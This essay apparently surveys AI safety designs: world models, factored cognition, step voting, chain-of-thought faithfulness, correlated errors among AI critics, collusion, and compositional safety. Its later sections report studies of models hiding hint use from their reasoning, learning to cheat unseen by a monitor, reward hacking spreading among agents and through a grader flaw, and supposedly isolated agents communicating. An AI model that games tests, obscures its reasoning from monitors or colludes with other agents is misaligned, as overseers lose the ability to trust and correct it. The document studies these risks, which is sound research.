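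### What LeCun and his colleagues have built

The world model is the most developed part of the design. Early JEPAs worked on still images. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, V-JEPA extended the method to video by predicting the representations of hidden regions.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a larger version that Meta trained on over a million hours of internet video. The model identified the right movement in 77.3% of clips on one standard test. On a harder test, where it had to predict what a person in a kitchen would do next, it scored 39.7% when allowed five guesses.

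The researchers then trained a version that takes a robot's actions into account, using less than 62 hours of robot video. They ran it on robot arms in two laboratories without collecting any training data there. Given a picture of the goal, the system searched for actions whose predicted result matched the picture, which is LeCun's planning method with a single cost term. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% for picking up unfamiliar objects and putting them in the right place.

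This is good evidence that a system can learn mostly by watching and then plan with what it has learned. It shows little about safety, because the only objective was to match the picture. For the longer tasks, people also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, so they were doing the configurator's job. LeCun had called the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal, because he couldn't say how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

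LeCun announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, aims to build world models that understand physics and can plan (Smith, 2025). It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" among the four properties it wants its systems to have. According to the encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, the company doesn't expect to sell a product for about five years, and its first partner is Nabla, which makes medical note-taking software.

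*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling large language models a dead end in July 2026. That view is hard to reconcile with the models' recent results in mathematics and programming, although his complaint is mostly about the physical world.

Results since V-JEPA 2 have been mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers published in late May by researchers close to LeCun found current models still brittle. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026) reports on an October study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero in which a small model trained on well-chosen data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. A better picture of the world would make the planner's predictions more accurate, but someone would still have to write the intrinsic cost.

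Outsiders may find it hard to follow what happens next. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story, describes AMI Labs as a leading example of secrecy in the field.

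## Reasoning in small readable steps: factored cognition and cognitive emulation

The modules in LeCun's design exchange lists of numbers that nobody can read. Other researchers want to divide reasoning into steps small enough for a person to check, and to keep everything passed between the steps readable. Their proposals assume that difficult thinking can be divided this way and that the visible steps are the ones that produce the answer.

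### One question broken into many

Factored cognition comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and from Ought, a non-profit research organisation. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines it as breaking up sophisticated reasoning "into many small and mostly independent tasks". A worker (a person or a language model) receives a question and either answers it or asks subquestions, which other workers handle in the same way. Each worker sees only its own question and the answers to any subquestions it asked.

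Suppose the county's engineer has an old footbridge and wants to know whether to keep it. The prices here are invented.

```
Is it cheaper to repair the old bridge for 30 years or replace it?
|-- What will repairs cost over 30 years?              $270,000
|   |-- What does one full repainting cost?             $60,000
|   |   |-- How much steel does this drawing show?       400 m2
|   |   `-- What do painters charge per square metre?      $150
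|   |-- How many repaintings will it need?                    3
|   `-- What does a new deck of this size cost?         $90,000
`-- What will a new bridge cost over 30 years?         $350,000
```

The answer is to repair the bridge, which saves $80,000. The worker who looks up painters' prices doesn't know that anyone is considering a new bridge, so it would struggle to slant its answer in favour of one. If the engineer doubts that three repaintings will be enough, she can ask someone else that question without redoing the rest.

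But nobody asked whether the old foundations will last 30 years, so the county could waste its money even if every answer in the tree is correct.

Ought calls a system like this process-based, because people supervise the steps. The opposite is an outcome-based system, which is trained end to end. The worker at the top combines the answers and gives the final one. The basic scheme has no rule for handling wrong answers from workers lower down, so a designer has to add one, such as asking several workers the same question.

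Christiano's larger plan, iterated distillation and amplification, also uses the tree to train better models. A model first learns to imitate people working on single questions. Many copies of it then work through a tree together, which should produce better answers than one copy could (amplification), and a new model learns to give those answers directly (distillation). The process repeats with the new model. If every worker asks two subquestions, 100 rounds would in theory approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers.

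If distillation trains the new model only to match answers to questions, the model answers without producing the tree's readable steps. Developers can preserve these steps by training models to imitate them one at a time and running the whole tree for every question, but that takes much more computation.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London AI company, announced a related proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, in February 2023. Its stated goal was to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". Conjecture used "magic" for the parts of an AI system that work without anyone understanding how, and it objected to powerful systems that are entirely magic. It wanted systems that reason in humanlike ways, so that people could follow the reasoning and predict the limits of what a system can do.

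The post *Cognitive Emulation* left out most of the technical details because other companies were racing to build general AI. Readers couldn't tell what the components would be, how they would be trained or what would happen when one failed, and many of the comments complained about this. One reader said that if anyone could follow the instruction "make non-magical, humanlike systems", not much of the alignment problem would be left. Another thought the plan resembled earlier attempts at AI, which had never worked nearly as well as deep learning.

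Readers also questioned whether humanlike reasoning is very safe or easy to follow, since people are often bad at explaining themselves. A defender replied that engineers could read and edit every connection in an artificial system, restore it to an earlier state, and run it through the same test thousands of times. These are advantages over a human employee, but ordinary language models have them too and are still hard to understand.

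The proposal later became more like a plan for business software. Conjecture's product page describes training language models for "specific, predictable tasks", using them sparingly among other components, and automating workflows with "reliable AI macros". In December 2024 the company published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software. Building software this way is sensible and may well make it easier to check, but that is a much smaller claim than the original one, which was about making very powerful AI safe.

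### Agents that keep their notes in English

Language-model agents provided a version of readable reasoning without any of this planning. AutoGPT, released in March 2023, was a scaffold that had a language model prompt itself in a loop. It wrote its plan and memories as text, and read the memories back later.

That year, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that agents of this kind reduce the risk of catastrophe because people can state an agent's goals in ordinary language and read its plans. Other advocates wanted to build "safety-first" architectures on the same basis. These would separate planning, evaluation and execution, as Drexler's open agency does, give some of the models no lasting memory, and let people freeze the agent and edit its notes.

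This works to the extent that the text controls what the agent does. If someone deletes "order the steel from supplier B" from the plan, an executor with no other information won't order it. But the notes don't record what happened inside the model when it chose supplier B. Today's heavier reinforcement learning also puts more of an agent's aims in its parameters, where editing the notes can't remove them.

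### A million steps without a mistake

Dividing a task into small steps creates more chances for error. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 1,000 steps all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is less than 1 in 20,000.

EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition*, an early test by an open research group, had GPT-3 break up arithmetic problems. The model made more mistakes as the problems got deeper, and one wrong step was enough to make the answer wrong.

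Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with this by checking every step as it happened. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *D* disks take at least 2*ᴰ* − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Models in 2025 that tried to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

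The system, called MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position, which the scaffold passes to the next call.

For each move, the scaffold collects several responses and accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other answer. Suppose a single response is right with probability *p*, which must be more than one half, and there is only one wrong answer competing with it. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

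*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle without a mistake.

| Lead needed (*k*) | Whole puzzle correct, if single responses are 99% reliable | Whole puzzle correct, if single responses are 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 2 | Practically zero | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | Over 99.99% |

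One or two extra votes make a large difference. The lead that the system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of votes needed per step grows much more slowly than the length of the task.

Voting depends on small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two responses would rarely agree on all of them, and most of the calls would be wasted. According to the formula that Meyerson and colleagues derive, this would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one move at a time, if each move were 99% reliable.

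The formula also assumes independent errors, but copies of one model can make the same errors, which voting can't remove. MAKER discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format, because these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Responses longer than about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Even so, a few moves were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

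With *k* set to 3, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model. More advanced reasoning models would have cost more without being much more reliable at single moves.

This is a striking result about reliability, but the puzzle suits the method very well. Every prompt included a winning strategy supplied by people. Each move depends only on the current position and the previous move, so the model can ignore everything earlier. The strategy allows only one right answer at each step, so the scaffold can count votes by looking for exact matches. A programmer could solve the whole puzzle with a few lines of code. Meyerson and colleagues know this and say they were testing whether models can execute a plan, not whether they can devise one. In a preliminary experiment, they had other agents propose ways to divide a problem and vote on them. The results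 were promising on multiplying large numbers, though people have long known how to break multiplication into steps.

They also claim that this approach is safer, because a model that sees only one step has little opportunity to do harm and small models avoid the dangers of very capable ones. That seems right for the Hanoi puzzle. In a harder task, though, the strategy has to come from somewhere. If it comes from a powerful model, the small models will carry out that model's plan even if the plan is harmful.

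A readable record also doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. A person who spent ten seconds on each of MAKER's moves would need about 2,900 hours, so in practice people would check a sample or have other programs do the checking.

### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation can be clear and still be no use for checking what the model is doing.

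*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) compared three ways for a model to show its reasoning. The model wrote an ordinary chain of thought, wrote and answered subquestions in one pass, or answered each subquestion in a new context without seeing the original question. The third method is small-scale factored cognition. It greatly improved faithfulness compared with a chain of thought, but kept only some of the chain of thought's gain in accuracy.

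Answering each question in a separate context applies Drexler's limit on information to single questions. If the original question mentions that the mayor wants a new bridge, this may affect the painting cost estimate of a model answering everything at once, without the answer showing it. A worker asked only for painters' prices doesn't receive this information.

Most models now reason in one long text. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They slipped hints into questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. They also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to do so more than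 99% of the time, but in most of these settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

An OpenAI study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), was more encouraging. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and about 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

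These results may be less contradictory than they look. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it will probably need to write something to work out a complicated cheat. So written reasoning is most informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without it and nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look good.

A different advantage of small steps is that a person can often check the answer and ignore the explanation. If a worker reports 400 square metres of steel, the engineer can measure the drawing herself. This doesn't work for a question like "which subquestions should we ask?", where the answer is a matter of judgement.

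### Insight that may not divide

The most serious doubt about factored cognition is whether difficult thinking can be broken into small pieces at all. Yudkowsky raised this doubt in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky's example was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without calculating all of its second derivatives. He chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough to someone who doesn't understand calculus. He imagined workers who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then hand over to someone else, and he asked how a long series of them could invent this method. The workers could follow instructions that together form a brilliant program, but then the insight would be in the program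 and none of the workers could check it.

Christiano agreed that splitting up the work can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought the dispute was about how far cognitive work can be divided, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

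Ought ran experiments with people as the workers. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes one from 2018 in which 103 programmers worked on mathematical puzzles for ten minutes each, passing their notes and code to the next person. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay teams started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. On one puzzle, a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 people, probably because nobody could understand the whole program in ten minutes.

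One participant recalled sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading ten pages of notes. The work went better when an earlier participant had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The four solved puzzles don't support strong conclusions. The players were inexperienced and spread thinly across the puzzles, and Goldhaber and Evans call the experiment exploratory. Each player could also see the whole problem, unlike the workers in a tree of subquestions.

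A later experiment was closer to the original idea. Ought (2020) had experts read a film review and make a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each looked at one step of the argument. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

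Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With one level of argument, the method classified 65% of 49 claims correctly, and with two levels, 69%. With two levels, it accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims, but only 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the scoring rules after seeing the data, and under another reasonable set of rules the 69% falls to 55%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

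One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the words "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer used to insult immature adults. This was clear from the whole review, but the evidence was too scattered for a short quotation to correct the impression. In other cases, a whole paragraph made it clear that the reviewer liked a film, although no single sentence did.

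People who have worked in engineering teams similarly complain that colleagues have to keep explaining things to each other because the parts of a project can never be fully separated. For example, the easiest way to fix a problem with a laser might be to change the software, but someone who knows only about the laser won't think of that.

Defenders answer that AI workers would have advantages over human teams. Copies of one model have no careers to protect, and developers can design a good way of dividing the work once and use it for every copy. These are fair points, but they mostly concern cooperation, which wasn't the problem for the judges who misunderstood "brats".

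A better reply is that the steps needn't be so small. A language model can read an entire film review in one step, and would then probably understand what "brats" meant. But a person checking that step would have to read the review too, and hardly anyone would read a thousand pages of engineering documents to check a single step.

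## Whether separate components check one another

If people can't read every step, other components have to do most of the checking. Drexler gives this job to critics and monitors, and LawZero gives it to the Predictor. The checkers might all make the same mistakes (correlated errors). They might also collude to bring about a result they are meant to prevent.

### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

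Suppose three critics review designs for the county's footbridge. Each misses 10% of faults, and a design goes ahead only if nobody objects. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a fault is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose all three learned from textbooks that hardly mention how a bridge sways when a crowd walks in step. Faults of this kind make up 5% of the total, and the critics never catch them. Each critic still misses 10% of faults overall, so the other half of its misses fall among the remaining 95% of faults. Its miss rate there is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If those other misses are independent, the share of faults that all three miss is

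0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

That is 50 times as many as before, although no single critic has become any worse.

| Number of critics | Faults that all miss, if errors are independent | Faults that all miss, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.00% |

Adding more critics of the same kind after the second catches almost no additional faults. A mediocre critic with different weaknesses would help much more. If it missed 30% of all faults, and the same share of the swaying faults, it would cut the total missed from 5% to 1.5%.

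Critics sometimes reject good designs, so letting any one critic block a design means losing some good ones. If each critic wrongly rejects 10% of good designs, independently of the others, three critics will block about 27% of them.

### How many mistakes language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

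Random guessing is a weak baseline, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But Kim and colleagues also found that when one model marked another's work, it gave credit for wrong answers that it would also have given. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself. It also underrated more accurate ones, so a weak critic may reject a strong planner's best ideas.

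Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this by measuring similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means that two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers without seeing the solutions. Every judge favoured models similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

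Two studies from 2026 estimate how many independent judges a panel is really worth. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together, their votes contain about as much evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

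Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors are probably defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on choosing the better response. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The invented example of the footbridge critics, with a correlation of about 0.47, is therefore not especially pessimistic.

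Forecasting errors also seem to be correlated across models, which matters for components that predict what a plan will do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, though on different questions.

### Whether different origins help

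Using critics from different companies seems to reduce shared errors only a little. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. On the first leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5.

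Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. They too found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. This complicates putting the best available model in every role, which Drexler's framework allows.

Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's errors more varied. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so they would raise many false alarms if each could block a plan. By majority vote, the mixed panel did worse than the GPT, Claude and Grok panel on general questions (91.5% against 93.3%) but better on safety questions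 (71.3% against 68.0%).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that low correlation isn't enough by itself. If two critics each miss 30% of faults independently, their errors are uncorrelated, but 9% of faults still get past both. Only 5.3% get past two of the footbridge critics, even though those critics share a blind spot. Comparing the critics' answers won't necessarily expose a shared error either, because an error that is consistent everywhere produces no contradiction.

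There is less evidence about training objectives. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra reinforcement learning, and the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. But they used only about 200 examples, and the direction of the effect depended on which models they included. Repeating the same training with a different random seed did little to reduce the correlation. Two versions of one model trained this way had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average between different models.

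Different kinds of judge may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and specialised decision models score work against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Ambiguous criteria and disagreement among the human raters may explain part of this overlap.

None of these experiments trained models from scratch on deliberately different data. LawZero's Predictor would have unusual training data and an unusual objective, so it might make quite different mistakes from the agents it guards. Nobody can measure this difference until LawZero has trained a Predictor.

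### Mistakes that come from the instructions

Separate training can't remove errors that start in a shared specification. Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers at two universities worked from one specification without talking to each other, and their programs still failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent.

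In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. They ran 48 versions on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Others failed because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

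Similarly, if the county's brief for a bridge omits wheelchair access, every critic may approve a design with steps.

Correlated errors make extra checkers less valuable, but voting still helped considerably. The average version failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 131.

The theory behind such experiments also explains when variety helps most. Let θ_A(*x*) be the chance that a checker built by method A fails on case *x*, and θ_B(*x*) the same for method B. If *m*_A and *m*_B are their average failure rates, the chance that both fail on a random case is

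*m*_A × *m*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if each method tends to be strong where the other is weak, and the pair then does better than two independent checkers. So designers should look for checkers with different weaknesses. A load model trained on measurements and an ordinary program that applies the building code are probably a better pair than two chatbots from rival companies.

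Designers can also measure the overlap by planting faults. With 100 planted faults, three independent critics would probably never all miss the same one, while the three with the blind spot would all miss the same five or so. But designers can only plant the kinds of fault they already know about.

### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

Correlated errors don't require bad intent, whereas collusion is a worry about systems with their own aims, such as a critic that approves a harmful plan because it shares the planner's goal. In chapter 20 of his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argues that designers can easily prevent such collusion, even among untrusted superintelligent systems. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds a condition about communication.

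| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | There are few | There are many |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | One defector can ruin it |
| Origins and objectives | The components have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and some of their goals conflict |
| Communication | Any component can contact any other | Messages pass through a few limited channels |
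| Decisions | They repeat, and everyone can observe them | Each is a single move, and most are unobservable |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows the situation | Components lack shared knowledge of it |

Drexler thinks good engineering produces what the right-hand column describes anyway. Designers already have reasons to use several planners and varied critics, including auditors and red teams (groups that deliberately attack a plan). He also recommends limiting each component's memory and information, which leaves the components with less shared history and knowledge. Any one critic could then expose a deceptive plan, so adding more untrusted critics would make the system safer.

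The strength of this argument depends on how independent the critics are. Suppose each of 20 critics has a 20% chance of exposing a harmful plan that the others want to hide. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. If they are so alike that they all make the same choice, the chance is 80%. Given the measurements of shared errors, models from different companies may not be very different, though those measurements don't show whether the models would collude.

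Sceptics reply that if 20 systems much smarter than people could all gain by cooperating, they would probably find a way that the designers hadn't thought of. They might not even need to communicate if each could predict what the others would do. Drexler answers that systems this clever would also realise that some of the others were unlike them and had opposing jobs, and that colluding was therefore risky. Drexler's argument works only if the designers have given the systems conflicting objectives, and telling a model to act as a critic may not be enough to do that.

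Drexler again puts the burden of proof on his opponents, who he thinks would need something like a theorem to dismiss such a promising approach. He is right that nobody has shown that collusion is inevitable. But his chapter is an informal argument with no experiments, and its claim that designers can "readily" avoid collusion needs evidence too.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) provides the best experimental evidence on the spread of misbehaviour in groups. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code would fail it. The rules required agents to report a faulty test and forbade writing code just to pass it.

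Most of the experiments used copies of a single OpenAI model. When the agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, all three will cheat about once in 3,000 attempts. If the rate is 94% each, all three will cheat 83% of the time.

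In one experiment, another copy of the same model reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated.

A warning from an honest agent in the team chat helped much more if the cheat hadn't yet been accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, and 82% did when it had been accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

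These teams were very different from the ones Drexler describes. Their members mostly had the same model and the same role, and in the longer experiments they could read one another's work over several rounds. Their objectives didn't conflict, and an honest agent usually had no power to stop the others. The agents weren't colluding in the strict sense, since each could cheat without help. Vaid suggests that they took the acceptance as permission or learned a method that worked.

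The experiments show that a shared record can cause agents to err together, even if each rarely errs on its own. This doesn't refute Drexler, but an open agency could have the same problem if its planners read one another's rejected plans. Vaid hasn't yet tested whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop errors from spreading.

Some of the results support Drexler's advice. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so removing the shared history removed most of the effect. The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. A few agents like this might slow the spread of cheating in a mixed team,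 especially if they could block other agents' work.

DeepMind saw cheating spread among 100 agents working together on 71 open problems, according to Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter. The agents had correctly solved 37 of the problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, a method for exploiting the flaw spread through their shared library, and the group used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

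Limiting communication should help against both cheating and collusion, but only if the limits hold. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found communication among about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in the July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Designers who rely on isolation to keep critics independent therefore need to test it while the system is running.

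## Whether safe components make a safe system

A system of safe components can be dangerous even if no components share errors or collude. Whether the system is safe depends on which property people care about. If no component can spend money, the system can't either. But if each of ten components can spend up to $100,000, the system can spend up to $1 million. And if one component can read a county's payroll file and another can send email, together they can publish every employee's salary, which neither could do alone.

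### Promises that fit together

Software engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to work out when a property carries over from the parts to the whole. For each component, they prove a conditional promise: the component guarantees something as long as the rest of the system meets an assumption. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes this as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which means that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. The simplest rule for combining two promises is:

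if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then M₁ and M₂ together have property P.

Here "true" means that M₂ needs no assumption. M₂ supplies exactly what M₁ relies on, so engineers can check each component separately.

Suppose the county has $300,000 for its footbridge. A planner writes a list of orders with a maximum price for each, and an executor places the orders.

| Component | Assumes | Promises |
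|---|---|---|
| Planner | Nothing | The prices in the plan add up to at most $300,000 |
| Executor | The prices in the plan add up to at most $300,000 | It only orders steel, orders timber or hires a crane, places each order once, and never pays more than the planned price |

Together, these promises mean that carrying out the plan costs at most $300,000, all spent on permitted things. A plan with $180,000 of steel, $60,000 of timber and a $45,000 crane can't cost more than $285,000, however the planner came up with it.

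The planner would probably be a language model, and nobody can prove that a language model always adds correctly. But a few lines of ordinary code can add up the prices and reject any plan over the limit. Nowaczyk recommends this kind of arrangement, in which a gateway validates each command before it takes effect.

No short program can check a requirement such as "this plan won't hurt anyone", so engineers may only have an estimate of how often a component fails to meet it. If the planner and the executor each fail to meet a requirement in 1% of projects, at most 2% of projects will have a failure. With 50 such components, that upper bound rises to 50%.

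Plans also change. Suppose the executor has already bought $180,000 of steel when the planner sends a new plan that calls for a different kind of steel, for $295,000. Both components meet their specifications, but the county spends $475,000. The engineers' proofs covered each plan separately and not the total, which was what the county cared about. Nowaczyk observes that when systems combine fast reactions with slower planning, failures usually come from poor coordination between the layers, such as unclear authority, rather than from either layer alone.

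The obvious repair is for the executor to report what it has spent and for the planner to stay within the remainder. But each component then relies on the other, and the simple rule doesn't allow circular arguments. Two neighbours who each promise to be quiet as long as the other is quiet can both make noise without breaking their promises. Engineers can avoid this problem by requiring each component to behave correctly at every step if the other has done so at all earlier steps. Neither component can then be the first to go wrong, so both behave correctly at every step.

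### Leaks around the interface

The proof also assumes that the planner and executor affect each other only through the plan. Suppose the $300,000 limit is in a settings file that both components can edit. The planner calculates that a good bridge costs $340,000 and changes the limit to match. The new plan passes the check, and nothing unusual crosses the declared interface. The proof is correct but applies only to a system with a fixed limit.

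Outsiders can use gaps like this too. *AgentRFC* (2026), which examines the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, describes a program that sends requests to one server, which forwards them to another. Text that an attacker plants on the second server travels back through the first to the program, which trusts it but can't check where it came from. The connection between the protocols is insecure even if each protocol is secure by itself.

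Computer security researchers have long known that two systems, each judged secure, can form an insecure one when connected. Franco and Gershenson (2026) cite McCullough's result showing this in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* and prove a similar result for AI agents.

Their paper also contains a broader impossibility proof. Imagine an agent that runs some program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires knowing whether the first program will finish, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this for every program. So no algorithm can correctly judge the safety of every agent that can run arbitrary code. The county can still prove things about an executor with only three permitted actions, and the impossibility proof is a good argument for building executors that way.

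A system can also fail without any leak, when its permitted connections let harmless abilities combine. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with the smallest possible example, in which one agent has ability *u*₁, another has *u*₂, and a forbidden result *f* requires both. The payroll reader and the email sender are one such pair. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is very simple. Of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed two or more abilities at once. Such combinations are therefore common, though most are presumably harmless.

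Spera concludes that checking components individually gives no guarantee about the system, however well designed the components are. That is true if the checks ignore what the components send each other. But an assume-guarantee proof could include a promise that the payroll reader never passes on salaries, which would block the combination. Spera, who works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on these methods, also gives a fast way to find dangerous combinations. A program starts with the agents' abilities, adds everything those abilities make possible, and repeats this until nothing new appears. It can only find combinations whose rules somebody has written down.

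### An agent made from a predictor

A system can also have agency when none of its components does. Scientist AI's Predictor is supposed to have no goals, for example, but a very short scaffold can turn it into an agent.

Suppose the county wants its footbridge open by 1 June. A program asks the Predictor about three possible actions.

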